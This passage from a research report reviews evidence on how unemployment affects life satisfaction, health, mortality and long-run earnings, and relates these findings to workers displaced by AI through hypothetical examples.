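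The same selection problem makes it hard to say whether the harm from unemployment grows with time. In the meta-analysis, people unemployed for more than a year or two scored 0.76 lower than people in work, more than twice the overall difference. But the German men's figures stay flat from year to year, and the most likely explanation is that the people who remain unemployed were less happy to begin with. *Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment* describes the same pattern in mental health, where the long-term unemployed are worse off but many studies that followed continuously unemployed people found very little further decline. An exception is Paul and Moser's longitudinal data, which showed mental health worsening again after 29 months, according to *Effects of a Health Promotion Program Based on a Train-the-Trainer Approach*.

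### Satisfaction falls at once, but mood may not

Yearly surveys miss what happens in the weeks around a job loss. Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2022) studied this period more closely in *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* by recruiting people who still had a job but expected to lose it. They could do this because German unemployment insurance requires employees who expect to lose their job to register as jobseekers three months ahead, or within three days of finding out if they have less notice.

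Every month, participants answered questions in a smartphone app about their sense of purpose, their relationships and how well they were managing their lives. On one day each month, the app prompted them six times to rate how happy, calm and awake they felt at that moment and whether what they were doing had a deeper meaning. Lawes and colleagues compared 95 people who became unemployed after a mass layoff or plant closure with 166 who had registered for the same reason but stayed in work. They measured the immediate effect of becoming unemployed as the difference between the two groups' changes from one month to the next.

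Satisfaction with life and with income fell in the first month of unemployment, but momentary mood and sense of purpose did not. All four measures changed little over the next few months. Among people who had registered for other reasons, such as an individual dismissal, satisfaction fell less, and the fall in life satisfaction was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

This does not prove that losing a job leaves mood unchanged. Everyone in the comparison group had also faced losing their job, so their mood may already have been low. Lawes and colleagues cite a study by Hentschel and colleagues that found worse moods for up to three years before a job loss as well as after it. A group of 95 is also too small to reveal a modest change, and only about 1% of the people invited ended up in the study. The study does show that people rate their lives lower when they become unemployed, even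 when they have expected it for months.

In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed people to divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each. According to Lawes and colleagues' summary, unemployed people felt worse than employed people during the same activities, but they spent more of the day on things that people enjoy. Knabe and colleagues called these the saddening effect and the time-composition effect. The second effect might explain why mood can hold up when life satisfaction doesn't.

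Losing a job can leave a person's average mood unchanged if having more time away from work makes up for enjoying that time less. Suppose Ruth is awake for 16 hours a day. When she had a job, she spent eight of them at work, with an average mood of 4 out of 10, and eight on other things, with an average of 7, so her average for the day was 5.5. Now she spends all 16 hours on other things, but she enjoys each dinner and each walk a little less than she used to, so her average for the day is still 5.5.

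Work seems to be one of the less pleasant parts of the day. In a large British study that prompted people at random moments, Bryson and MacKerron found that being at work lowered happiness by about 8 percentage points compared with other activities. Other time-use studies disagree about how the moods of unemployed and employed people compare. Krueger and Mueller found that unemployed people were sadder and more often in pain than employed people but about as happy and no more stressed, while Hoang and Knabe found that the unemployed enjoyed their time more. Nearly all of these studies compare different people at one point in time, so their results may partly reflect who becomes unemployed.

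In these studies, unemployment does modest harm to how people feel from hour to hour, but large harm to how well their lives are going by their own standards. The larger harm lasts as long as the unemployment, and most people care about both.

### Why the harm exceeds the lost income

Losing a salary is an obvious reason for unemployed people to be less satisfied, but it doesn't seem to be the main one. The German estimates already hold household income constant. In the equations of Clark and colleagues, an extra 1,000 a month in household income raised men's satisfaction by between 0.003 and 0.021 points. Even at the higher figure, a man would need 36,000 more a month to make up for being unemployed. That amount shouldn't be taken literally, since small yearly changes in reported income are a poor guide to what lasting poverty does. Still, it is so large that something other than the current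 month's income must cause much of the harm.

In *Employment and Unemployment* (1982), the social psychologist Marie Jahoda gave the best-known account of what people lose besides pay when they become unemployed. She distinguished a job's manifest function, which is pay, from its latent functions, which are by-products. A job structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside their family, involves them in a purpose larger than their own, gives them a status and an identity, and keeps them regularly active. On Jahoda's theory, unemployed people suffer because they lose these by-products as well as their pay.

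David Fryer replied in 1986 that Jahoda had misdescribed the unemployed. Gedikli and colleagues note that her theory treats them as passive, as though people need an employer to organise their lives. Fryer saw people as "agents actively striving for purposeful self-determination", who make plans and try to carry them out. He argued that unemployment harms them because poverty and an uncertain future make planning impossible. Tomas can fill his days, but he can't sign up for a two-year course or book a holiday when he doesn't know whether he can pay the rent in March.

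The two theories make different predictions about unusual cases. Someone who loses a job but keeps a secure income should suffer badly if Jahoda is right and only a little if Fryer is. The predictions are reversed for a volunteer with a full timetable and no money. The dispute matters for AI because governments could replace displaced workers' incomes far more easily than their colleagues and routines.

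Researchers usually test the theories with ordinary unemployed people. They measure factors such as income, social contact and time structure, and check how much the mental health gap between employed and unemployed people shrinks when they control for each one. According to *Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment*, studies in Australia and Europe have found support for both theories. Unemployed people have less money and less of what Jahoda described, and where researchers tested it, each shortage explained part of the harm. Longitudinal studies that Lawes and colleagues cite also support Jahoda. So neither theory is enough alone, and I don't know of a reliable estimate of how much of the harm each explains.

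Such tests also tend to understate the support for Fryer's account, because they hold this month's income constant but not a person's savings, debts or expectations for next year, which determine whether that person can plan. They can overstate the support for Jahoda's account, because a depressed person may stop seeing friends, in which case the lack of contact is a result of the harm and not its cause.

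In monthly German data, Lawes and colleagues found that people's satisfaction with their income fell as soon as they became unemployed, while their sense of purpose and their relationships did not change immediately. This fits Fryer's theory better than the theory that the harm comes from losing the latent functions of work, though the loss of routine and company may take longer to have an effect. Neither theory easily explains why unemployed people become more satisfied when they retire, since retirement changes little in their days. Paul and Moser found that unemployed people who cared most about having a job were the most distressed, so part of the harm also seems to come from falling short of a standard.

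### Men, women and countries

Unemployment lowers men's life satisfaction more than women's in most of these data. In the meta-analysis, the difference was 0.80 for men and 0.52 for women. Both are far above the overall figure of 0.25 because only some studies reported the sexes separately, so their ratio is more informative than their size. The British panel shows a smaller gap in life satisfaction. It shows no greater harm to men's mental health, and women's shortfall was slightly larger in the first year.

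Gedikli and colleagues think the reason is that many societies expect men to have a job and accept other roles for women. If so, the gap should narrow as expectations change, and there are signs that it does. They cite Longhi and colleagues, who found that women and men with more egalitarian views lose more satisfaction when they become unemployed than people with traditional views. Age and education made no significant difference in the meta-analysis, but only 11 to 15 samples allowed a test.

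Most of the apparent differences between countries depend on whether one or two large studies are included. Gedikli and colleagues sorted countries by how strongly people expect one another to work. With all studies included, unemployed people scored 0.22 lower in countries where that norm is strong and 0.20 lower where it is weaker. The strong-norm figure rises to 1.25, for Germany, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland, only when they leave out one study, by Luo, which contributed about 80% of the people in that group. Strictness of employment protection made a large difference until they removed two large studies, and then almost none.

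The contrast between Europe and elsewhere is more robust. The difference was 0.41 in European samples and 0.25 in samples from the United States, Canada and Australia, and dropping the least reliable estimates narrowed this gap but did not close it. Nobody has established why. Unemployment benefits may play a part, as may the number of other people out of work, since high local unemployment reduced the effect in British data that What Works Wellbeing describes. The contrast makes these findings harder to apply to AI, because nearly all the early evidence of lost jobs is American, while the best evidence on what unemployment does to people year by year is German and British. An American who loses a job to AI may suffer somewhat less per year of unemployment than the German figures imply, but no American panel in this report shows whether that person would adapt any faster.

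## What remains after a new job is found

Tomas found work at his old salary and is still less satisfied than he would be if he had kept his old job. Researchers have disagreed since the late 1990s about how common that is. Some find that people who return to work regain their earlier life satisfaction within two years, while others find that they are still less satisfied after five. All of them studied ordinary unemployment before generative AI.

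### The evidence for a well-being scar

The best-known evidence for a scar comes from *Scarring* (Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey, 1999; published in final form in 2001). They used the West German panel from 1984 to 1994 to estimate how the share of the past three years a person had spent unemployed was related to their current life satisfaction, holding income, family and other circumstances constant. The table gives the estimated chance that a typical man of 35, married with one child, rates his life at 8 or higher.

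| | No unemployment in the past three years | Unemployed for 60% of the past three years |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job now | 53% | 34% |
| Unemployed now | 39% | 34% |

Employed men who had been through a long spell of unemployment were less likely to be satisfied than men who had only just become unemployed. The evidence for women was weaker. Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey also concluded that people get used to unemployment, because losing a job made no difference to the satisfaction of men with a history of unemployment. But unemployed men with that history were no happier than unemployed men without it. The gap between employed and unemployed men closed only because a history of unemployment made employed men so much less satisfied.

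These figures can't show that the loss of satisfaction is permanent. Someone who was unemployed for 60% of the past three years has worked for at most about 14 months of them, so the estimate describes people who have not been back at work for long. It also compares different people, and those who spent more time unemployed may always have been less satisfied.

Lucas, Clark and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for 15 years in *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004). Satisfaction fell sharply when people became unemployed and then moved back towards its earlier level, but on average it did not fully recover, even after they had found work. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to a new spell as people who had not, which is evidence against the idea that people get used to unemployment.

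There is also evidence from outside Germany. *Decreased well-being after job loss* (Baumann, 2015) cites Young's 2012 finding that Americans lost more than twice as much satisfaction when they became unemployed as they gained when they returned to work. Baumann's own study covers workers from five Swiss factories that closed in 2009 and 2010. About two years later, those who had found work rated their lives at 7.5 on average, compared with the 7.7 they recalled from before the closure. Among those who were unemployed, the average had fallen from 8.2 to 5.4. A comparison group of Swiss workers who kept their jobs stayed at 8.0.

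The average scar of 0.2 points is small, but individual changes varied widely. About 60% of the workers with new jobs had moved by no more than a point. The rest split about evenly between those at least two points better off and those at least two points worse off, so roughly one in five suffered a large loss. The study's weak point is that Baumann relied on workers' memories for the ratings before the closure. The unemployed workers recalled being more satisfied than the average Swiss worker, and Baumann suspects that hardship had made the past look better to them.

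### The evidence that people recover

Most of the studies that find no lasting harm survey people at shorter intervals. *The Impact of Employment Transitions on Subjective Well-being* (Hurd, Rohwedder and Tassot, 2014) used 42 waves of a monthly American survey from November 2009 to April 2013, when unemployment was very high. In the first month of unemployment, life satisfaction fell by 0.21 points on a five-point scale for single people and 0.14 for married people. It stayed down until they found work, then rose within a month and did not fall back. People who had been out of work for longer gained more from a new job, whereas they would be expected to gain less if longer unemployment did more lasting harm.

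Hurd and colleagues could follow only 192 cases from a job through unemployment to another job. They found no significant difference in well-being before and after, except that people were more satisfied with their job or daily activities afterward. A sample that small could easily miss a small lasting loss of well-being. The baseline for this comparison was also the two months before unemployment, when satisfaction may already have fallen.

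In their data, when one spouse lost a job, the other's life satisfaction also fell, though by less than the first spouse's. It did not rise when the job loser first went back to work, but it did when the new job reached its fourth month.

Rauf's *Getting a Job, Again* (2021) is a stronger test because it follows people for much longer. It uses the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey, to reconstruct the monthly work histories of people of prime working age over 17 years. Within two years of finding work, people's well-being had returned to the path it would have followed without unemployment, however long they had been out of work. Recovery varied somewhat with how stable their later employment was, but every group returned to that path.

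*The Restorative Effect of Work after Unemployment*, by Zhou, Zou and colleagues, covers 4,221 spells of unemployment in Britain, about half of which ended in a job. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction was 0.07 points below baseline in the year before the job loss and 0.30 below in the first year of unemployment. It was 0.07 above baseline in the first year of the new job and indistinguishable from baseline from the second year on. Zhou and colleagues compare the early high to a honeymoon that wears off as the job becomes familiar.

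The baselines are probably too low by about a tenth of a point, which makes a full recovery slightly easier to find. The main analysis uses each person's average satisfaction over all the survey years, including the unhappy ones. A second analysis uses satisfaction in the year before the job loss, when it had already begun to fall.

The other half of the spells ended with people leaving the labour force, for example to retire, look after family or live with a long-term illness. Their satisfaction rose when they stopped looking for work but was still 0.10 points below baseline in the first year and 0.12 below in the fifth. People who stop looking or retire, as some of the displaced Americans described earlier did, miss whatever recovery a new job brings.

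### When the new job does not last

Eberl, Collischon and Wolbring (2022), in *Subjective Well-Being Scarring Through Unemployment*, went back to the German panel. They allowed for the possibility that life satisfaction was already on a different path in people who later became unemployed, and still found a shortfall at least five years after people returned to work. It appeared in men and women, and after both short and long spells of unemployment. Further analysis showed that repeated unemployment explained the shortfall.

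Repeat spells of unemployment can look like a lasting scar in group averages. Suppose 100 people find work and all return to their baseline satisfaction. Five years later, 20 of them are unemployed again and one point below it. The group's average is then 0.2 points below baseline, though no one with a job is less satisfied than before. Zhou and colleagues suspect that earlier studies mistook this effect for a scar because they treated all the years after a spell of unemployment as one stage. Their own study included only people who found work and then had no further change of employment status.

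Studying only people who keep a new job for years can understate the harm of losing a job. These people are probably healthier and luckier than those who lose the new job, and comparing each person with themselves over time doesn't fully correct for that. The risk of losing the next job is also part of the harm to a worker who has just lost one. Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey cite evidence on British men that unemployment itself makes later unemployment more likely, so a second spell may be partly a result of the first.

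So what happens to Tomas depends a great deal on whether his new job lasts. If his next employer also buys an AI system for claims a year later, the studies that followed people in steady jobs barely apply to him, and the German finding is a better guide.

### Country, stigma and the calendar

Repeat spells can't explain the whole disagreement, because Rauf found a return to baseline even among people with unstable work. One possible reason is the country. In a summary published by FAU, the German university where the study was done, Eberl suggests that unemployment carries a greater stigma in Germany, where the law makes dismissal difficult, than in the United States, where employers hire and fire freely. People may plausibly judge someone less for losing a job where many others do too. But neither study measured stigma, and Young found a scar among Americans. Young and Rauf used the same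 American panel, so their disagreement must come from method, not country.

Survey timing is one such matter of method. A survey that asks people once a year whether they are unemployed will catch an eight-month spell about two times in three and a two-month spell about one time in six. Rauf criticises earlier research for giving too much weight to long-term unemployment in this way. The criticism is sound but may not explain much, since Rauf and Eberl et al. both found that the length of the spell made little difference to the harm that remained afterwards.

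Asking people to look back over the year catches short spells of unemployment but adds memory errors. *Unemployment, retrospective error, and life satisfaction* compares what people in the German panel reported while unemployed with what they reported a year later. A year later, they left out 13% of the spells and misreported another 7%. If people forget the spells that hurt least, studies that rely on recall will overstate the average scar. But forgotten spells also put people who have been unemployed into the comparison group, which makes the scar look smaller, and nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

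Studies may also mistake the ordinary decline in life satisfaction during people's thirties for a scar, since satisfaction in the early German data was lowest at about age 42. Rauf adjusts for age. Eberl and colleagues allow for different trends and still find a scar, so age is unlikely to be the whole explanation in Germany.

There is fairly good evidence for Britain and the United States that people in a lasting new job return to their old level, or close to it. That evidence doesn't rule out a shortfall of 0.1 or 0.2 points, which would matter. A shortfall of 0.2 points that lasts five years adds up to one point-year, about what a German man loses in a year of unemployment.

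### Fear of losing the next job

Knabe and Rätzel (2008), in *Scarring or Scaring?*, argued that people who have been unemployed remain less satisfied after returning to work because they expect to lose their jobs again. In the German panel from 1984 to 2005, 14% of employed people who had spent less than a third of the past three years unemployed were very concerned about their job security, compared with 33% of those who had been unemployed for more than two thirds of that time.

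Knabe and Rätzel repeated Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey's analysis on these data, with and without people's answers about job security. Comparing each man with himself over time, they estimated a coefficient of −0.29 for past unemployment among men with jobs. When they held worry about job security constant, it shrank to −0.17 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient for being very worried was −0.91. These coefficients are not points on the satisfaction scale and can only be compared with one another. Men who were very worried about their jobs were less satisfied than unemployed men who expected to find work easily, whose coefficient was −0.53.

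Knabe and Rätzel concluded that unemployment is "scaring" and not "scarring", but their results support the first claim better than the second. The original scar of −0.29 had a standard error of 0.17, so it was barely detectable. The remaining −0.17 has about the same standard error and is compatible with no scar or with one as large as the original. Among women with jobs, past unemployment was associated with higher satisfaction, perhaps because of the same honeymoon that Zhou and colleagues saw in Britain. When Knabe and Rätzel compared different people, worry about job security accounted for only about 30% of the scar, and the rest remained clearly visible.

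It is also unclear whether worrying about work makes people miserable or the reverse, since people who are miserable for other reasons are likely to worry more about their jobs.

Even if fear of losing another job fully explained why Tomas is less satisfied than he was, the original job loss would still be hurting him through that fear. A job he believed was safe would help. A worker replaced by an AI system may find it harder to believe a new job is safe than someone whose factory closed, since the next employer could adopt the same technology. No panel study has yet tested this.

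### A worse job

The new job may also be worse than the old one. According to Jahoda's theory, this should matter little, because almost any job provides a routine, colleagues and a recognised place in society. Zhou and colleagues tested the idea by looking separately at people who had moved from full-time to part-time work, from a permanent to a temporary contract, or to lower pay. All three groups returned to their baseline about as well as people whose new jobs resembled their old ones. Those who moved into temporary jobs did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

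This is weak evidence that job quality doesn't matter. Zhou and colleagues calculated each comparison's statistical power, the chance that it would detect a real effect, as 23% for the move to part-time work, 16% for the move to a temporary contract and 13% for the move to lower pay. Each comparison was therefore likely to find no effect even if there was one. The researchers also suggest that months of hardship may have lowered what people expect from a job, in which case some of the recovery would be adaptation to a worse job.

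By contrast, among Baumann's Swiss workers who had found new jobs, the best predictors of a change in life satisfaction were changes in the standing they felt their job gave them and in their relationships with friends. Pay seemed to matter less. A 10% raise went with a 0.08-point increase in satisfaction. At that rate, Ruth's 20% pay cut would lower her satisfaction by about 0.16 points, though a cut may well hurt more than a raise of the same size helps.

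Some of the link with status may come from the questionnaire. Baumann asked about life satisfaction straight after a series of questions about the new job, and people tend to answer general questions based on whatever they have just been thinking about. The friendship questions came later, so this problem is less likely to affect them, but a dissatisfied person may also see friends less or judge them more harshly. The finding still fits the spread in the Swiss figures. If recovery depends on the quality of a person's new job and social life, some people should end up better off than before and others much worse off.

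### Looking back after working life

People may also carry a lasting change in how they see their own lives. While they are still working, this is hard to tell apart from the effects of a worse job or the fear of losing it. *Looking back in anger?* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2019) avoids this problem by studying German retirees. They have no job to lose or dislike, and 95% of those in the sample said in their first year of retirement that they definitely would not work again. If retirees who had been unemployed are still less satisfied than they would otherwise have been, neither fear nor a worse job can be the reason.

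In Hetschko and colleagues' 2014 draft, people who had never been unemployed and retired straight from a job gave their lives an average rating of 7.4 in their first interview as retirees. The average was 6.1 among those who were unemployed when they retired and had also been unemployed before. Differences in income, wealth and personality accounted for about 0.5 points of this 1.3-point gap. The rest isn't proof that unemployment did lasting harm, because unhappy people are more likely to lose their jobs.

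Hetschko and colleagues therefore followed the same people from work into retirement. They compared the change in life satisfaction among people who had been unemployed just before retiring with the change among people who had retired directly from a job. For people who had been unemployed only once, the change was slightly worse than for those who retired from a job, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers argued that people who end up unemployed late in their careers had often had worse jobs, so leaving work was a bigger relief to them, which hid the lasting harm of unemployment. After they held satisfaction with the job and its security constant, the previously unemployed showed a shortfall of 0.29 points in the first year of retirement and 0.22 in later years. The shortfall remained when they controlled for health.

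In the draft, this scar appeared only in people who had never been unemployed before. In the published version, it appears whether or not people had been unemployed earlier, but only if their unemployment was involuntary, meaning they had neither caused it nor helped to cause it. Smaller pensions don't fully explain the scar.

The two versions disagree about who has a scar, and in the draft it appeared only after one particular adjustment, so the estimate seems sensitive to how researchers set up the comparison. The published result still makes sense, because people are more likely to resent an ending they didn't choose. But this explanation was reached by ruling out others. The data show that something other than fear, pay and working conditions remains, but they can't show whether it is a changed view of one's own life or something else, such as lost friendships.

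Similar evidence comes from a survey of older people across Europe, described in UCD's *new work on scarring effects on unemployment in europe*. Each six months of past unemployment predicted lower life satisfaction after age 50. This held after the researchers adjusted for many differences between people and countries, but they could not compare people's life satisfaction with what it was before they were unemployed. The link between past unemployment and depression disappeared once they adjusted for individual characteristics.

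### Physical health and mortality

Panel studies of satisfaction leave out death, the worst outcome, because they rely on survey answers. *The Far-Reaching Impact of Job Loss and Unemployment*, a research review, links displacement to declines in physical and psychological health. The length of unemployment may matter more for health than for satisfaction. *The interplay of gender, social context, and long-term unemployment effects* reports that in East Germany after reunification, people with short or long spells of unemployment were less satisfied with their lives than others, but only those with long spells rated their health lower.

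The main evidence on mortality comes from Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), who matched the employment records of Pennsylvania workers in the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. Among men who had been with their employer for years, death rates in the year after displacement were 50% to 100% higher than they would otherwise have been. The excess shrank quickly but was still 10% to 15% twenty years later. If the excess lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

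If 4 in every 1,000 men in their forties would have died in a given year anyway, an excess of 50% to 100% means 2 to 4 more deaths. Twenty years later, if 20 in every 1,000 would have died anyway, an excess of 10% to 15% means 2 or 3 more deaths that year. The number of extra deaths each year stays about the same even though the percentage falls, because older people die more often.

Using Danish national registers, Browning and Heinesen (2012) also found higher mortality among workers who lost their jobs in plant closures. The excess was largest soon after the closure and smaller, though still present, over the following twenty years. These workers had more deaths from heart and circulatory disease and from suicide, and more illness related to alcohol. Denmark has public health care and generous unemployment benefits, so the American result can't be due only to workers losing their health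 insurance.

These deaths probably have several causes. The jump in the first year suggests acute stress, drinking and suicide. Sullivan and von Wachter found that mortality rose more among men who lost more of their earnings, which suggests that lasting money trouble also contributes.

Nobody knows whether job losses from AI will have the same effect. The Pennsylvanian men had long careers, and many lost their jobs in a deep recession in places that depended on a few large employers. An office worker who finds a similar job within a month faces much less hardship. A 55-year-old claims handler who has spent thirty years at one insurer, in a town where the other insurers are also cutting staff, is in a situation closer to that of the men in the study.

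## Pay after a job is lost to technology

In Sullivan and von Wachter's study of Pennsylvanian men, mortality rose most for those who had lost the most pay. Economists can measure lost pay more precisely than lost satisfaction because tax and social security offices record earnings every year. But workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 have at most two years of earnings since their job loss, and it takes a decade or more to find out how long a pay loss lasts. The long-run evidence therefore comes from people who lost work to earlier technologies, recessions and plant closures.

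### Measuring an earnings scar

Ruth's new job pays a fifth less than her old one, but her earnings scar may be larger than that because she would probably have had raises if she had kept her old job. Economists therefore estimate a baseline for pay, much as they do for life satisfaction, by looking at similar people who kept their jobs.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, applied this method to Pennsylvania. They took quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 for a 5% sample of the state's employees and merged them with information about the employers. They then compared 9,568 people who left their firm between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. Everyone in the comparison had worked for the same employer since at least 1974. In slightly simpler notation, their equation is:

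yᵢₜ = aᵢ + wᵢ·t + gₜ + b·Xᵢₜ + Σₖ dₖ·Dᵏᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

This equation is like the one for life satisfaction, but y is now the pay of worker i in quarter t, and X covers only age and sex. The new term wᵢ·t lets each person's pay grow at its own rate, and the new term gₜ is the change in everyone's pay in that quarter. Dᵏ equals 1 if the worker left the firm k quarters earlier and 0 otherwise, so d₂₄ is the loss six years later. The equation also includes the twenty quarters before the worker left.

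The researchers focused mainly on workers who left firms that had shrunk by more than 30%, since few of them would have left by choice. Six years after leaving, these workers earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their old pay, and the gap had hardly narrowed since the third year. Their pay had started to fall behind three years before they left, and by their last quarter at the firm it was already about $1,000 short. If the researchers had used only one year of earlier pay, they would have estimated a loss nearly 50% smaller.

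The estimated loss also depends on the comparison group. When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers only with those who stayed at the same shrinking firm, the estimate fell by about a fifth, because the workers who stayed had also fallen behind workers elsewhere. The main comparison may overstate the loss, because it uses people who kept their jobs until at least 1986, which nobody can count on in advance. But the sample also left out anyone who had no earnings in Pennsylvania for a whole calendar year, probably including some of the worst-off workers.

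In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter used national Social Security records to follow men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, for up to twenty years. The men were aged 50 or under and had spent at least three years with an employer of 50 or more people. If the layoff came during an economic expansion, their earnings were 25% below the baseline in the first year and still about 10% below it ten to twenty years later. If it came during a recession, the loss was 39% in the first year and 15% to 20% in the second decade.

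Davis and von Wachter added up these losses over twenty years, discounting future losses by 5% a year so that a dollar lost in ten years counts for less than a dollar lost now. Men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay if unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. On average they lost 12% of what they would otherwise have earned. By the same method, a pay cut of a fifth that lasts twenty years, as Ruth's might, comes to about 2.6 years of her old salary.

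These studies focus on the kinds of job loss that do the most damage. American employers laid off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think that many of those layoffs, perhaps most, caused little hardship. In Pennsylvania, pay fell about half as much for people who left firms that were not in trouble as for those who left troubled firms, and it recovered within three to five years.

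### Why pay stays low

Some of what Ruth knows is useful only at her old insurer or in insurance claims, and she won't be paid for that knowledge if her next job doesn't use it. Earnings losses tend to be larger for people with more years in a job, industry or occupation, according to research that Davis and von Wachter review. In Pennsylvania, factory workers who had to leave manufacturing lost 38% of their expected pay, while those who found another manufacturing job lost about half as much.

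Skills can't be the whole explanation, though. Factory workers who found a job in the same narrow industry still lost 20%, and those who moved to a different manufacturing industry lost 18%. Jacobson and colleagues concluded that workers had lost something tied to their old employer, but could not identify what it was.

One possible cause of lasting pay loss is the loss of an employer pay premium. Some firms pay more than others for the same work, and a worker who loses a job at one of them may find only average pay elsewhere, whatever their skills. Using German administrative data, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023) found that moves to lower-paying firms were key to the long-lasting fall in wages. In Washington State, however, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) found in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* that lost premiums explained only 17% of the losses of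 workers displaced in the Great Recession. Most of those losses came from hourly wages that dropped at once and recovered slowly, for reasons other than the employer's general pay level. The premium's importance may therefore vary between labour markets.

Workers can also lose their place on what economists call the job ladder. People often raise their pay by moving to slightly better jobs, but someone who is unemployed has to take what is available and start climbing again. Davis and von Wachter tested an economic model that includes this ladder, and it produced losses less than a quarter as large as the real ones, so the ladder doesn't explain most of the lasting loss of pay either.

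Whether a worker can recover from a pay cut depends partly on its cause. Ruth could regain a lost pay premium or a higher position on the job ladder at another insurer that still employs claims handlers, but changing employers will not help if AI has made her skills less valuable to every insurer.

### When the occupation itself has changed

In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), Braxton and Taska estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. In their account, employers create new jobs in the old occupation but require skills that the displaced worker does not have. The worker then moves to an occupation that still uses the old skills but pays less. Other insurers might still be advertising for claims handlers, for example, but only for people who have supervised an AI claims system, so Ruth might take a job answering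 customers' calls instead.

Braxton and Taska measured technological change by how much each occupation's requirements for computer and software skills grew between 2007 and 2017, using almost all online job advertisements. They took displaced workers' occupations and earnings from the US Labor Department's survey. In their summary, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, they report that people displaced from the occupations with the fastest-growing requirements lost the most pay, and that this result came mainly from those who changed occupation.

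The 45% estimate covers software in the decade before generative AI. The occupations where software requirements grew fastest may also have differed from the others in ways that led to larger pay losses after job loss. The survey relies on workers' memory of their old pay, and Davis and von Wachter note that it tends to show smaller losses than administrative records do. Still, the mechanism seems likely to apply to AI, since employers can add AI skills to job advertisements long before they stop hiring for the occupation.

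People who lose jobs to technology fall further behind in earnings than people who lose them for other reasons, according to an April 2026 Goldman Sachs research note. Mei and Jessica Rindels, another of the bank's economists, used surveys that had followed more than 20,000 Americans, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s. They identified the occupations that technology had shrunk most in each decade since 1980 and tracked the people who lost jobs in them. Over the next ten years, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers, according to *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026). So about half of the shortfall is associated with having worked in an occupation that technology was shrinking, beyond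 the effect of displacement in general.

Mei and Rindels attribute the extra loss mainly to moves into more routine jobs that need fewer analytical and interpersonal skills. Losses were about half as large for younger, college-educated and urban workers, who changed occupation more readily and more often moved into work that the new technology complemented. But people who lost a job between the ages of 25 and 35 still built up less wealth afterwards, largely because they bought homes later.

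The 10 points describe what happened to people in occupations that earlier technologies had shrunk, since nobody in the data can have spent ten years recovering from a job loss caused by generative AI. News coverage nonetheless presented these results as the effects of losing a job to AI, as in CNN's headline *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment* (Wallace).

A technology can also reduce some workers' pay while their occupation grows. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to separate technologies that replace labour from those that make it more productive. Labour-saving technologies were followed by lower earnings and more job loss among all kinds of workers. Labour-augmenting technologies raised employment and total wages in the occupation, but the earnings of its older and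 highly paid workers tended to fall. An AI system that helps novices handle claims as well as veterans could similarly bring more people into the occupation while lowering what employers will pay for Ruth's experience.

### What happened to Swedes in shrinking occupations

The studies above start with people who lost a job. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) starts with everyone who worked in an occupation that later shrank, whether or not they lost a job. The researchers used American handbooks of occupations to find ones where US employment had fallen by at least 25% since the mid-1980s, such as typists, telephone operators and welders, and matched them to Swedish records covering the whole population. Their main sample is about 877,000 Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 in 1985. About 13% of all Swedish employees that year worked in occupations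 that would later decline.

People who started in a declining occupation earned about 5% less in total between 1986 and 2013 than people of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 income who started in other occupations. The gap was about 2% when Edin and colleagues compared people who also started in similar occupations and industries. This stricter comparison leaves less room for other explanations, but it covers milder declines. In it, declining occupations ended up with about a fifth to a quarter fewer jobs relative to the others, compared with about a third fewer in the first comparison.

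Edin and colleagues regard the 2% to 5% as an upper limit on the average loss. People in other occupations probably gained from the new technology, through cheaper goods or higher demand for their work, so part of the gap comes from their gains. The loss still came to between one and about two years of a worker's starting pay over 28 years, depending on the comparison.

People in the bottom third of earners within their occupation lost more than the average, at 8% to 11% of their career earnings and more than a year of employment. The simplest economic model of how people choose occupations predicts the opposite. In Edin and colleagues' example, the best typists should lose most when demand for typing falls, because they earn much more by typing than they could in any other job, while the worst typists could earn about the same as cashiers. To fit the data, Edin and colleagues had to assume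 that changing jobs takes longer for people who will be less good at the new one. Under that assumption, good typists move before their jobs disappear, while poor typists wait until they lose their jobs and spend months looking for another.

Sweden spends heavily on helping displaced workers, so losses might well be larger elsewhere. An earlier version of the study by Edin and colleagues also covered the United States and found similarly modest average losses, though the estimates were noisier. When the researchers looked only at occupational declines linked to technology, the losses were about the same as for other declines.

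### Why some losses are 3% and others 25%

At first sight the Swedish figures seem to conflict with the American ones. They answer different questions:

| Source | Whose loss | Compared with | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and colleagues | Long-serving Pennsylvanians who left shrinking firms | Workers who kept their jobs | 25% of pay, six years later |
| Davis and von Wachter | American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs | Men who stayed with their employers | 12% of earnings over 20 years |
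| Lichtenberg, on Goldman Sachs | Americans who lost jobs in occupations shrunk by technology | People never displaced | About 10 points less earnings growth over 10 years |
| Edin and colleagues | Everyone who worked in a Swedish occupation that later shrank | Similar people in other occupations | 2% to 5% of earnings over 28 years |

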